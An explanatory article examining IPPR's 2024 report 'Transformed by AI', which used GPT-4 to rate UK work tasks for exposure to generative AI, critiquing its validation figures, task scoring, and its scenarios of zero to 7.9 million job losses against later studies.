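# "Transformed by AI": IPPR's 2024 report on generative AI and UK jobs

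## What is the report, and how did it measure exposure to AI?

*Transformed by AI* is a study of how generative AI could affect UK jobs. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, published it on 27 March 2024. Carsten Jung, then IPPR's senior economist, and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan, a senior research fellow, wrote the report. They used "generative AI" to mean software that reads and writes text, computer code and data. Their reference point was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released a year earlier.

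"Transformed by AI" first estimates how much of the UK's work AI could speed up. To make this estimate, the authors had GPT-4 assess how useful it would be for about 22,000 work tasks. They then used the estimate to build scenarios ranging from no job losses to 7.9 million, so the scenarios can be no more reliable than GPT-4's assessments.

### Sceptics, warners and four phases

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan sort earlier writing on automation into two camps. The "sceptics" expect little disruption in the coming years. Bell, writing for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, pointed out that 14 years of predictions of imminent technological unemployment had not come true. The economist David Autor and his co-authors found that around 60 per cent of today's American jobs did not exist in 1940, which suggests that new work tends to replace old. The "warners" answer that past trends are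 a poor guide because the new systems can do things that earlier machines could not. The estimates Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite on this side include McKinsey's, that 30 per cent of hours worked in the US could be automated, and one by IMF staff, that 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, though not all of them are at risk.

"Transformed by AI" agrees with those who warn about the technology, but it also accepts the sceptics' point that AI had not yet had significant effects on employment, and it expects no immediate "job apocalypse". It still expects fast adoption, comparing ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months with the roughly 120 years that steam engines took to spread. That comparison is weak because trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around an engine. The report's better argument is that employers need little new equipment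 because most office work already happens on computers.

The report then divides adoption into phases. In phase 0, under way since 2023, individuals experiment with the tools occasionally while technology companies invest in platforms. In phase 1, organisations choose easy uses, where AI fits into existing systems without much change to how people work. In phase 2, they give AI access to their own data and let it carry out actions such as placing orders. Phase 3 would need new social norms or regulation, for example to let AI advise patients on treatment or make personnel decisions.

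Phases 1 and 2 carry the two headline figures. With "here and now" AI, meaning tools already usable in early 2024, 11 per cent of tasks are exposed. With "integrated" AI, a model of GPT-4's level connected to databases and other software, the share is 59 per cent. IPPR's publicity used other names for the same two stages, and Workplace Insight's *Up to 8 million UK jobs already at risk from AI* repeats them: a "first wave" and a "second wave". The report gives no figure for phase 3. (One sentence in it places the assessment in phases 2 and 3, but the description that follows, work needing no great change of norms, fits only phases 1 and 2.)

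### From a list of tasks to a percentage

"Transformed by AI" takes its task data from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. To apply the data to the UK, the authors used a table shared by four other researchers, called a crosswalk, that pairs American occupations with British ones. This let them attach tasks to the occupations in the Labour Force Survey, the official household survey that records people's jobs, hours and pay.

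The matching assumes that a British worker does roughly what an American with the corresponding job title does. In *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe the same step in a different UK study as an extra layer of translation with its own assumed equivalences. The assumption is probably harmless for carpenters but riskier where law and institutions shape the work, as in human resources or school administration.

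For each task, IPPR asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no to whether a person in that occupation could do it at least 50 per cent faster with GPT-4 or a similar model. A separate context prompt described what the AI could do.

The share of yes answers became the occupation's exposure score. If GPT-4 answered yes for five of an occupation's 20 tasks, and all tasks counted equally, its exposure would be 25 per cent. The authors call their score weighted but do not set out the weights. They then scaled the results by hours worked, so that common jobs count for more than rare ones. If the occupation in this example took up 2 per cent of all hours, it would add half a percentage point to the national figure. This is why the report can describe 59 per cent both as a share of tasks and as a share of hours.

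"Transformed by AI" counts a task as exposed if a person would do it faster with AI. The report states that its figures would have been significantly lower if it had counted only tasks AI could take over entirely.

For integrated AI, IPPR gave GPT-4 a longer context prompt, which described a system that could search the internet, run code, analyse images and video, store data and operate other software. GPT-4 had to answer no if a task involved exercising authority, usually called for significant empathy, carried high stakes, or would first need significant reorganisation, such as installing cameras or starting to record information. IPPR wrote these rules to keep phase 3 out of the count. The 59 per cent is therefore a technical estimate that includes a social judgement about which work people would be willing to hand over.

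An appendix table shows how the authors themselves judged particular tasks:

- **Marketing, sales and advertising directors analysing trends to forecast conditions.** Yes for both kinds of AI, because existing tools already speed up data analysis.
- **Human resources officers monitoring whether a company keeps to its labour agreements.** No for here and now AI, yes for integrated AI. A system holding the agreements could check them against infringements that employees report, perhaps through an app.
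- **University lecturers leading classroom discussions.** No for both. The authors can picture AI doing this in a virtual classroom, but that would mean redesigning teaching, which belongs to phase 3.

The human resources example fits poorly with the prompt's rules. The prompt lists having to start recording information as a reason to answer no, and employees would be doing that if they had to begin reporting infringements through an app. The same problem affects one of the report's illustrations of phase 2, an AI that orders supplies for a restaurant kitchen once staff log the stock in an app. The answer depends on how much reorganisation counts as "significant", which GPT-4 had to judge separately for each task. A stricter reading would change the answer from yes to no for a good deal of office work.

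### What came from "GPTs are GPTs"

IPPR modelled its method on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study of the American workforce by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, led from OpenAI. They sorted 19,265 O*NET tasks into categories. E0 means no exposure. E1 means a language model alone could cut the time a task takes by at least half. E2 means the model alone could not, but software built on top of it could. A further category, E3, covers image tools and is folded into E2 for the analysis. IPPR's "here and now" AI corresponds roughly to E1, and its "integrated" AI to E1 and E2 together.

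In Eloundou and colleagues' study, GPT-4 put 14 per cent of all tasks in E1 and 56 per cent in E1 or E2. IPPR's figures were 11 and 59 per cent. They are close partly by luck, since IPPR weighted by British working hours and worded its questions differently. Eloundou and colleagues asked about halving the time a task takes while keeping the quality the same. IPPR's question mentions only speed, and its "50 per cent faster" can mean either halving the time or working at one and a half times the speed, which saves only a third of the time. Both differences make a yes more likely in IPPR's version, while its rules on authority, empathy and stakes make a yes less likely.

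The larger difference is that IPPR's headline figures come from GPT-4's ratings alone, with humans scoring only a sample as a check. Eloundou and colleagues collected ratings from both humans and GPT-4, and presented the human ones as their main results. Their human raters put 47 per cent of tasks in E1 or E2, nine percentage points below GPT-4's figure.

Eloundou and colleagues warn against treating either the human or the model ratings as the truth. The human raters were the study's authors and annotators who had worked on OpenAI's models. They knew the technology but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they mostly rated general work activities without seeing which jobs these belonged to. Both the people and the model tended to have trouble with tasks where several people would have to change their habits, and with tasks where a rule or norm calls for human judgement or empathy.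 IPPR gave instructions to answer no for much the same kinds of task, which settled by rule cases that the earlier study had left in dispute.

### Do the validation figures hold up?

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan checked a sample of GPT-4's answers against their own scoring. They report 87 per cent agreement for "here and now" AI and 76 per cent for "integrated" AI. They also report a correlation of 0.8 on a sample of 250 tasks in an appendix.

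GPT-4's 87 per cent agreement with the authors is less impressive than it sounds. If about 11 per cent of tasks are exposed, a rater who always answered no would agree with the authors about 89 per cent of the time. Two raters who each said yes to a random 11 per cent of tasks would agree on about 80 per cent, and GPT-4's result is only about a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement. These estimates assume that the sample resembled the whole list and that the authors said yes about as often as GPT-4 did; the report gives figures for neither.

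The 76 per cent score is the stronger result. Because 59 per cent of tasks were exposed, always answering yes would score 59 per cent, and answering at random would score about 52 per cent. GPT-4 scored halfway between 52 and 100 per cent.

*GPTs are GPTs* shows the same effect. For E1, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 80.8 per cent of labels, but the correlation between them was 0.223. When the measure also counted exposure through added software, agreement was 82.1 per cent and the correlation was 0.654. When few tasks are labelled exposed, two raters can agree on nearly all labels and still disagree about which tasks are exposed.

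IPPR's correlation of 0.8 is also higher than its reported agreement rates allow for yes/no labels. If two raters agree on a share p of cases, the correlation between their labels can be at most p/(2 − p). It reaches that maximum only when every disagreement runs in the same direction and the agreed cases split evenly between yes and no. The maximum is 0.61 at 76 per cent agreement and 0.77 at 87 per cent. A correlation of 0.8 needs at least 89 per cent agreement, which is more than "Transformed by AI" reports for either kind of AI.

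So the 0.8 must describe something other than the yes/no answers behind the agreement figures. Perhaps the authors correlated graded scores or averages over groups of tasks, or used a different sample or a later version of the prompt. The report does not explain the difference, so the 0.8 should not be counted as further support alongside the other two figures.

"Transformed by AI" says that IPPR's researchers used their own principles for judging tasks to "fine tune" GPT-4's assessment, and that the long prompt gave scores similar to their own. This is a sensible way to make a model follow instructions, and Eloundou and colleagues did it too. But once researchers have adjusted a prompt until the model agrees with them, the agreement shows that the model can reproduce their judgements, not that those judgements are right. The report mentions no separate set of tasks kept back for a final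 test. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned research, analysis and monitoring. The report calls these cases "borderline", but they are a large part of what office workers do.

### Can a language model rate its own usefulness?

The best-known objection to this kind of study came four months later and concerned a report by another think tank, the Tony Blair Institute. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), published in July, estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. Like IPPR, the institute used GPT-4 to assess tasks from O*NET. In 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said the researchers "might as well be shaking" a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy. In her view, asking the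 model in two different ways could not make its output evidence.

The Tony Blair Institute defended its method partly on practical grounds, arguing in its paper that expert judgement on every task would have made the analysis intractable. In a statement reproduced in PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024), the institute added that its staff had refined their rules on about 200 tasks, checking the output against expert assessments, before applying them to 20,000. The paper also reported that its estimated time savings for two occupations, 24.7 and 19.5 per cent, were close to those in an experiment on similar work. IPPR could make the same practical argument and point to its own hand-scored sample, but its report does not compare GPT-4's answers with measured time savings.

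In *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, Dallas Card doubted that experts would do much better, because tasks are hard for anyone to judge out of context. For example, it is unclear what it means for AI to "do" the compiling of data for an environmental report when some software already does part of it and better software would change the job. Card wanted extensive validation and enough published detail for others to repeat the work. IPPR partly meets the second demand by printing its question and the longer prompt.

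Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, later had three newer models score the same tasks using the Eloundou rubric, and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the average job had 14 per cent of its tasks exposed at the low end and 51 per cent at the high end. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 ranked accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The researchers call the approach "circular" and advise anyone using such scores to report results from several models, whereas IPPR reported results from one.

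The closest British test is somewhat more encouraging. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of UK occupations. The models largely agreed on how to rank jobs by exposure, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but disagreed on how exposed the jobs were. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending only on which model did the rating. When the researchers raised the required time saving from a quarter to a half, that share fell from 29 per cent to 4 per cent, while the order of jobs hardly changed.

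The scores are also modestly related to whether workers report using AI. If one worker reports using AI and another does not, the index of Henseke and colleagues scores the user higher about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers caution that language models and workers both reflect the same public discussion of what AI is good for, so they could share a mistake that adding more models would not reveal.

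This supports IPPR's ranking of jobs less than it might seem. Henseke and colleagues asked nine models for probabilities on broad activities and averaged the results, while IPPR asked one model for a single yes or no on narrow tasks. When the British team tried the original Eloundou rubric, which also requires a single category, the ratings correlated at only 0.57 with the same model's usual ones and predicted AI use less well. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores jobs by how readily AI could learn their tasks through trial and error. Its scores correlate at above 0.9 with those of Eloundou and colleagues across all occupations, but at only around 0.4 once the comparison leaves out tasks that are physically out of reach for AI. Some gap is natural because the two studies measure different things, but much of the apparent consensus seems to come from the easy judgement that AI does not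 do manual work such as bricklaying. The order is much less certain within office work, where IPPR's findings matter most.

The model's age is a separate problem. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared older and newer versions of the same models and found that the older ones gave task scores about 0.1 lower on average and ranked roles somewhat differently. IPPR's 11 per cent is based on GPT-4's assessment of the tools of early 2024, and a newer model would probably give a higher figure with the same prompt.

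Records of what people ask chatbots to do offer another check. However, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that they reflect one platform's users, and that people may not use AI for a suitable task because of cost or lack of access. Measures built from these records are also not always independent of the older ratings. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a prominent measure built from conversations with Claude is partly based on the Eloundou scores.

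IPPR asked about time savings, and the direct way to measure those is to time people doing the work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has designed a randomised trial to measure how much AI speeds people up on a selection of O*NET work activities. A trial can cover only a few activities, far fewer than 22,000, but its results would show whether AI really halves the time needed where a model predicted it would.

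## Which tasks, occupations and workers were found most exposed?

IPPR's results put most of the exposure in office work and almost none in manual work. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan sorted the economy's tasks into five types and gave the share of each type that counts as exposed:

| Type of task | Here and now AI | Integrated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive cognitive and analytical | 19% | 70% |
| Organisational and strategic | 13% | 78% |
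| Non-repetitive cognitive and analytical | 8% | 72% |
| Interpersonal and communication | 5% | 40% |
| Manual, operational and technical | 0% | 10% |

The "organisational and strategic" category includes more ordinary work than its name suggests, such as scheduling equipment inspections, managing stock, bookkeeping and paying money into the bank. Routine and non-routine cognitive tasks are also hard to tell apart. IPPR's press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), gives "database management" as an example of routine work and "creating and maintaining databases" as an example of non-routine work.

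Since the 1970s, automation has mostly affected routine work, because programmers could write down its rules. "Here and now" AI still follows that pattern, with repetitive cognitive tasks more than twice as exposed as non-repetitive ones, but integrated AI exposes both equally.

The exposure figures for the five task types do not average out to the report's headline figures. Interpersonal tasks take up about 32 per cent of working hours, and interpersonal and manual tasks together take up about half. Even if all the remaining hours went on organisational tasks, the most exposed type, exposure to integrated AI would be about 54 per cent, not the headline 59. The table may weight tasks equally within each type while the headline figure weights them by hours, but the report does not explain the gap.

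### Why connecting the model matters so much

A chatbot on its own can work only with what a person gives it. To schedule an equipment inspection, for example, someone has to look up when the machine was last checked, find an available engineer, write to them and enter the date in a calendar. The chatbot speeds up the writing, which is a small part of the job. A model that can read the maintenance records and edit the calendar could do most of the rest. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan argue more generally that access to other systems makes a model much more useful even if the model itself does not improve.

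"Transformed by AI" gives the example of a secondary school teacher preparing reports on pupils. IPPR judged that a chatbot would need too much administration and oversight from the teacher for the task to count as exposed to it, but that a system with access to pupils' records could speed the work up significantly.

The yes/no scoring makes the jump in exposure look larger. A task on which AI saves a third of the time may count as unexposed, then count in full once the saving passes the threshold. If many office tasks are just below the threshold, a moderate improvement in AI makes them all count as exposed at once. Exposure rises less for interpersonal tasks, partly because of the prompt's rules on empathy and authority.

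### Secretaries first, then brokers and tax experts

Exposure in the first wave is concentrated in a few occupations. Personal assistants and other secretaries rank highest, with 69 per cent of their tasks exposed, followed by human resources administrators at 68 per cent. Three occupations tie for third at 65 per cent: marketing associate professionals; authors, writers and translators; and "other researchers" (a statistical category for researchers with no specified discipline).

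The second wave adds finance officers, brokers, shop owners, sales administrators, database administrators, IT managers, taxation experts, production technicians and graphic designers. "Transformed by AI" also lists barristers, educational professionals and financial managers as better-paid workers whose exposure rises. It gives no percentages for these occupations.

"Transformed by AI" classes 6 per cent of jobs as "automatable" by "here and now" AI and two-thirds as highly exposed to integrated AI. "Automatable" is the wrong word, because the measure covers only whether a person could work faster.

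The list can be checked against a later index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. For the latest version, Gmyrek, Berg and their co-authors (2025) surveyed about 1,640 workers on which tasks AI could automate, had experts review many of the answers, and used two language models to extend the ratings to almost 30,000 tasks. Dwan-O'Reilly (2026) converted the results to British occupations in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, a study for the Greater London Authority. Level 4 means AI could automate most of an occupation's current tasks, and "limited" means it leaves most of them relatively unaffected.

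| Occupation | Place in IPPR's report | Level in Dwan-O'Reilly |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources administrators | First wave, 68% | 4 |
| Personal assistants and other secretaries | First wave, 69% | 3 |
| Marketing associate professionals | First wave, 65% | 3 |
| Authors, writers and translators | First wave, 65% | 3 |
| Other researchers | First wave, 65% | 2 |
| Finance officers, brokers, sales administrators | Second wave | 4 |
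| Database administrators, IT managers, taxation experts | Second wave | 3 |
| Shop owners, graphic designers | Second wave | 2 |
| Barristers, financial managers and directors | Second wave | Limited |

Both studies rate clerical work as highly exposed, but they rank occupations differently. The ILO's index places brokers and finance officers, who are in IPPR's second wave, above four of the top five occupations in IPPR's first wave. Some of the difference arises because the studies asked different questions, since AI could help a barrister draft much faster without being able to take over the task. But barristers are a strange example for IPPR to choose, because its prompt ruled out high-stakes tasks.

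### Women

The claim that AI will affect women significantly more than men in the first wave is based on one chart in the appendix, which plots each occupation's exposure to "here and now" AI against the share of its workers who are women. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan report no correlation or other statistic for the chart. They attribute the greater effect to women being more likely to hold secretarial and administrative jobs.

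A chart of occupations cannot show how much more exposed the average woman is than the average man, because that also depends on how many people work in each occupation. IPPR had the employment data to work this out. "Transformed by AI" also has no matching chart for integrated AI, so the finding applies only to the first wave.

Later studies find that women are much more likely than men to hold the most exposed jobs, but that average exposure differs little or not at all between the sexes. In high-income countries, Gmyrek and Berg put 9.6 per cent of women's employment in the highest exposure category, against 3.5 per cent of men's. For London, Dwan-O'Reilly found 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men at Level 4, but similar overall exposure for both sexes. Both results come from the ILO's index, so they count as one piece of evidence.

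Henseke and colleagues built a separate index from a survey of British workers and found almost no gap between women and men. On a scale from 0 to 100, women averaged 0.04 points higher than men, and the difference was no more than two points with any of the nine models used for the rating. IPPR's claim is therefore reasonable for clerical jobs but not for women's work in general.

Some of the ILO's publicity suggests a wider gap. Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* cites a March 2026 brief in which 29 per cent of female-dominated occupations were exposed, compared with 16 per cent of male-dominated ones. Like those in IPPR's chart, these figures are for occupations, not workers.

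### Entry-level, young and part-time workers

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that newcomers to a job face more risk than experienced people doing the same job. They put the gap at 14 percentage points among administrative workers and 16 across all jobs. They measured experience by O\*NET "job zones", and each figure is the difference between one zone and the next.

O*NET OnLine's *Job Zones* groups occupations into five zones by the education, experience and training they need. Zone 1 includes dishwashers and baristas, Zone 2 customer service representatives, Zone 3 electricians, Zone 4 database administrators and Zone 5 lawyers. A newly qualified lawyer and one with 30 years' experience are both in Zone 5. The comparison therefore shows how occupations that need less preparation differ from those that need more, but it cannot separate junior from senior staff in the same occupation.

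The 16-point figure is also hard to take literally. A 16-point fall in exposure at each step from Zone 1 to Zone 5 would add up to 64 points, but Zone 1 includes cleaners and landscaping workers, who largely do the kind of manual work that IPPR scored at zero for "here and now" AI. The figure makes more sense as a comparison between similar occupations, such as two kinds of clerk, but the report does not explain how it was calculated.

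IPPR's press release also says that young people are at high risk because firms will hire fewer people for entry-level jobs and use AI instead. The full report has no breakdown by age, and its evidence on hiring is a handful of American examples, such as IBM pausing recruitment for back-office jobs that AI could replace. A hiring freeze probably does hurt young people more, since more of them are looking for a first job, but this is an argument about how employers behave, not a result of the task analysis.

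Later exposure studies do not settle the question. In London, Dwan-O'Reilly found 52 per cent of workers aged 16 to 29 in exposed occupations, against 39 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Across Britain, Henseke and colleagues found that workers in their thirties, forties and fifties ranked about seven points higher for exposure than those in their twenties. London's many young graduates in office careers may explain part of the difference. The entry-level claim, though, is about junior and senior staff in the same occupation. Dwan-O'Reilly gives everyone in an occupation the same exposure level, so the London figures cannot compare them. The index of Henseke and colleagues can differ between people in the same occupation, because it weights tasks by how important each worker said they were. When the researchers compared workers within occupations, they could no longer distinguish the age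 differences from zero. Age is only a rough guide to seniority, but the result lends no support to the entry-level claim. (What has happened to hiring since is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

The report offers even less evidence about part-time workers. Its summary lists part-time jobs among the most exposed in the first phase, and the press release repeats the claim, but neither gives a figure. The claim could well be true, since many women in administrative jobs work part-time. IPPR had data on working hours, so it could have tested this.

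### Does AI reach low earners or high earners?

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan found that here-and-now AI affects medium-paid occupations, some low-paid ones and very few high-paid ones. Many low-paid jobs, such as cleaning, are manual and have almost no exposure. IPPR's press release leaves out this qualification when it describes people on medium and low wages as the "most exposed to being replaced by AI", and it also makes a stronger claim by referring to replacement rather than exposure alone.

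The report's text says that exposure to integrated AI rises more for higher earners, but the title of the matching appendix chart describes exposure as "fairly evenly spread across wage levels". Both can be true if high earners start from a lower level, since a larger rise may only bring them up to everyone else. But a reader who sees only the text could easily conclude that integrated AI mainly affects the well paid, which the chart's title does not support.

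Two earlier American studies, by Eloundou and colleagues and by Felten and colleagues, found higher earners more exposed. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan attribute the disagreement with their own findings mainly to timing. In their view, AI affects back-office work first and better-paid work later, once firms connect it to their systems. Their results for that later stage are closer to those of the earlier studies.

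This explanation is fair for Eloundou and colleagues, who also counted tasks that need added software. It works less well for Felten and co-authors. Their measure, as Dwan-O'Reilly describes it, compares what AI can do with the human abilities each job needs and has no stages of adoption. Even with integrated AI, IPPR finds that exposure is spread roughly evenly across pay levels.

IPPR's own rules probably explain some of the remaining difference. Senior managers, surgeons and judges do a lot of work that involves authority or high stakes, so the rules would lower measured exposure among the highest paid, whatever the technology could do.

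The later British evidence is closer to the American studies for office work as a whole. Henseke and colleagues looked at skill, which is related to pay but distinct from it. Workers in the most skilled group of occupations had an average exposure rank of 69 out of 100, compared with 14 for those in the least skilled group. Clerical workers belong to the second-highest group, which averaged 65.

Dwan-O'Reilly found the greatest exposure at both ends of London's pay scale. The clerical jobs at Level 4 are mostly between the 10th and 30th percentiles of earnings. Many workers between the 70th and 90th percentiles have professional jobs at Levels 2 and 3, where AI could automate only some tasks. This partly supports IPPR's picture of lower-paid office workers as the most heavily exposed. It gives less support to the idea that professionals are exposed later, because in the ILO's index both groups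 are exposed to the same early-2025 tools.

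## How does exposure become anything from no job losses to 7.9 million?

Exposure alone does not settle how many people employers would need, because a firm can use the time AI saves to produce more or to employ fewer people. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan worked through three versions of that choice for each kind of AI. The output gains are yearly:

| Scenario | Here and now AI: jobs lost | Here and now AI: output gained | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: output gained |
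|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 0 | £92bn (4% of GDP) | 0 | £305bn (13.4%) |
| Central | 545,000 | £64bn (3.1%) | 4.4 million | £144bn (6.3%) |
| Displacement only | 1.5 million | £0 | 7.9 million | £0 |

(The press release from IPPR has £306bn in place of £305bn, and the report's policy chapter puts the largest gain at 12 per cent of GDP.)

All six results assume that firms use AI wherever it can help, that workers do exposed tasks 50 per cent faster, and that other tasks take as long as before. In the augmentation scenario, everyone keeps their job and customers buy all the extra output. In the displacement scenario, customers buy no more than before, so employers need fewer people, and those who lose their jobs find no other work. The central scenario applies the augmentation assumptions to some jobs and the displacement assumptions to others. None of the scenarios specifies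 when these changes would happen.

The zeros in the table are therefore assumptions. The augmentation scenario has no job losses because it assumes everyone stays employed, and the displacement scenario has no GDP gain because it assumes output stays fixed. Fixed output is questionable, since 7.9 million people without wages would spend less. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite economic modelling of this effect, and they describe the displacement scenario as "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes".

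The assumptions about speed and adoption can be compared with evidence. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) lists measured gains in speed of 59 per cent for writing, 56 for software development, 44 for IT support, 34 for legal work and 25 for consulting. Only writing and software development exceed 50 per cent, though the experiments predate the newer reasoning models and agents. British firms were much further from full adoption. In mid-2025 about one in five used AI or planned to, and fewer than a third of employees used it in the firms that had adopted it.

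### A workforce of 100

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and 60 per cent of its work is exposed. If AI halves the time that exposed tasks take, 30 people can do what 60 did. The other tasks still need 40 people, so the occupation needs 70 workers to produce the same output, and 30 jobs are lost.

If "50 per cent faster" instead means one and a half times the speed, 40 people can do what 60 did, so the occupation needs 80 people and loses 20 jobs. Under augmentation, all 100 people keep their jobs on either reading, and they produce 43 per cent more if AI halves the time or 25 per cent more if they work at 1.5 times the speed.

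The share of jobs an occupation can lose is therefore at most half the share of its tasks that are exposed to AI. This makes it hard to accept Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's claim that "here and now" AI could displace about a third of jobs in administrative occupations in the central scenario. For that to happen, about two-thirds of the whole group's tasks would need to be exposed, and even the most exposed occupation in the economy reaches only 69 per cent. The chart behind the claim sorts jobs into those exposed to displacement, to augmentation and to neither. The figure of a third may therefore be the share of administrative jobs in occupations where cuts would happen, not the share that would disappear.

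The example also shows why the largest productivity gains in the central scenario are in the occupations most at risk: 35 per cent for secretarial work, 32 per cent for customer service and 27 per cent for administration. When 70 people produce what 100 used to, output per worker rises by 43 per cent, although the firm produces no more than before. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan note that the remaining workers might receive this gain as higher wages, or the owners might keep all of it as profit.

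### The 40 per cent cut-off

In the central scenario, employers cut jobs in occupations with more than 40 per cent exposure and use AI to augment workers in the rest. If AI halves the time exposed tasks take, an occupation of 100,000 people with 39 per cent exposure has no job losses, and its output rises by about 24 per cent. In an occupation of the same size with 41 per cent exposure, 20,500 people lose their jobs and output does not change.

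A difference of two percentage points is well within the error of the ratings. If an occupation has 20 tasks that count equally, each of GPT-4's yes/no answers is worth five points, so one different answer could change whether thousands of people keep their jobs in the model.

Some kind of threshold is defensible, because an employer can rarely cut a post by saving a little of many people's time, while a job that AI speeds up throughout is easier to merge with another. But job losses also depend on how much more customers would buy if the work became cheaper, which exposure does not measure. If both became cheaper, a company might want much more software but no more payroll runs. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan recognise this problem in their example of a copywriter who can produce 30 per cent more copy, but whose clients may not need that much more. They give no reason for setting the threshold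 at 40 per cent, and no results for other thresholds.

"Central" therefore means between the two extreme cases, not most likely. The central scenario for integrated AI has 56 per cent of the maximum job losses and 47 per cent of the maximum GDP gain, roughly what one would expect from dividing the economy between those extremes.

### Do the totals add up?

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan don't publish their formula for the job losses or the number of workers they applied it to, so the calculations below are a reconstruction.

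The UK has about 33 million workers, and 59 per cent of their work is exposed to integrated AI. Halving the time this work takes would remove 9.7 million jobs, and doing it at 1.5 times the speed would remove 6.5 million. For here and now AI, the results are 1.8 million and 1.2 million. The published maximums, 7.9 million and 1.5 million, each lie between the two results. Halving the time would produce both maximums if the calculation covered about 27 million workers. IPPR may have left out the self-employed, or counted part-time workers as fractions of a full-time job, but this is a guess.

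The 4.4 million figure is harder to reproduce. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan class two-thirds of jobs as highly exposed to integrated AI, and in their chart of task types "high" means above 40 per cent. If it means the same for jobs, the remaining third can account for at most 13 of the 59 points of exposure. Highly exposed jobs should then make up more than three-quarters of the maximum losses, or about 6 million jobs. Either "highly exposed" means something different for jobs, or the central scenario uses another rule that the report doesn't state.

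The GDP figures raise a similar problem. From the first wave to the second, exposure and maximum job losses both rise more than fivefold, but the maximum GDP gain rises only 3.3-fold. All three depend on the same time savings, so they should grow by roughly the same factor. IPPR values output by pay and found that exposure rises more for high earners in the second wave, which ought to make the GDP gain grow faster than the job losses. IPPR does not explain why it grows more slowly.

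The table's figure of 3.1 per cent of GDP for £64bn also looks like a slip. The other entries imply a GDP of about £2.3 trillion, which would make £64bn 2.8 per cent.

### Where would displaced workers go?

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also tested whether people who lost their jobs in the central scenario could move into similar ones. They used software that compares the wording of task descriptions to match the tasks AI could not speed up in the lost jobs with those it could not speed up in the remaining jobs. They allowed only moves between jobs of broadly similar seniority.

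Many of the matches moved workers from one back-office job to another. The most common moves included about 140,000 people going from miscellaneous administrative jobs into transport and distribution management, and 120,000 from customer service into shop work. Newcomers would equal more than 75 per cent of the existing workforce in some elementary administrative occupations, and about 50 per cent in some hospitality jobs. IPPR assumed that employers in these occupations would not need more staff, so the newcomers would push wages down unless everyone worked shorter hours.

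These numbers are a better guide to crowding than to where people would really go. Similar wording does not mean that a person could get the job, and the occupations with the largest inflows include barristers and judges, who need years of legal training. An inflow of 75 per cent may also mean few people if the occupation is small.

The report's historical argument is stronger than its job-loss figures. New work has replaced old work in the past, but often over decades, as children took different jobs from their parents rather than adults retraining. The new work has not always gone to the people who lost out. Many women lost paid work when textile production moved from homes into factories, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite research showing that women's share of employment did not return to its late 18th-century peak until the 1980s.

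### Why did the Tony Blair Institute get a smaller number?

Other researchers assumed that new jobs would appear in time. *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, published by the Tony Blair Institute in November 2024, projects that 1 to 3 million people would lose their jobs over several decades. The institute's best guess is that the rise in unemployment would peak in the low hundreds of thousands.

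The two think tanks give similar estimates of how much work AI could save. The institute's estimate is 22.9 per cent of all working time, which for 33 million workers equals the time of about 7.6 million people, close to IPPR's 7.9 million. The estimates are not independent, because both teams had GPT-4 rate tasks from O*NET. The institute also counted time saved by AI-controlled equipment such as cameras and robots.

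The number of job losses depends on what firms do with the time AI saves. IPPR modelled only the private sector, where the savings equal the work of 6 million people. In its main scenario, "tailwind", firms turn a quarter of the savings into job cuts and use the rest to expand or develop new products, which results in 1.5 million job losses. In its displacement scenario, firms turn all the savings into job cuts.

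The institute then spread the losses over time. In the main scenario, 10 per cent of firms use AI effectively by the early 2030s and 90 per cent by 2050. In the technical annex to *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, Gorsky (2024) sets each year's redundancies in proportion to that year's share of the rollout. Redundancies from AI peak at nearly 100,000 a year around 2040, compared with a recent average of 450,000 a year from all causes. Economic growth and new kinds of work bring people back into employment, so only some of the 1.5 million are out of work at any one time.

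| Tony Blair Institute scenario | Jobs lost in total | Delay before new kinds of work appear | Peak rise in unemployment | GDP gain by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind (main) | 1.5 million | 5 years | 340,000 | 11% |
| Jet stream | 1.5 million | 3 years | 290,000 | 14% |
| Whirlwind | 3 million | 10 years | 1.5 million | 14% |
| Breeze | 800,000 | 10 years | 400,000 | 5% |

The figure to compare with IPPR's 7.9 million is the 1.5 million. Comparing the 7.9 million with the 340,000 is misleading, because the 7.9 million is a total of jobs lost, while the 340,000 is a rise in unemployment at a single moment.

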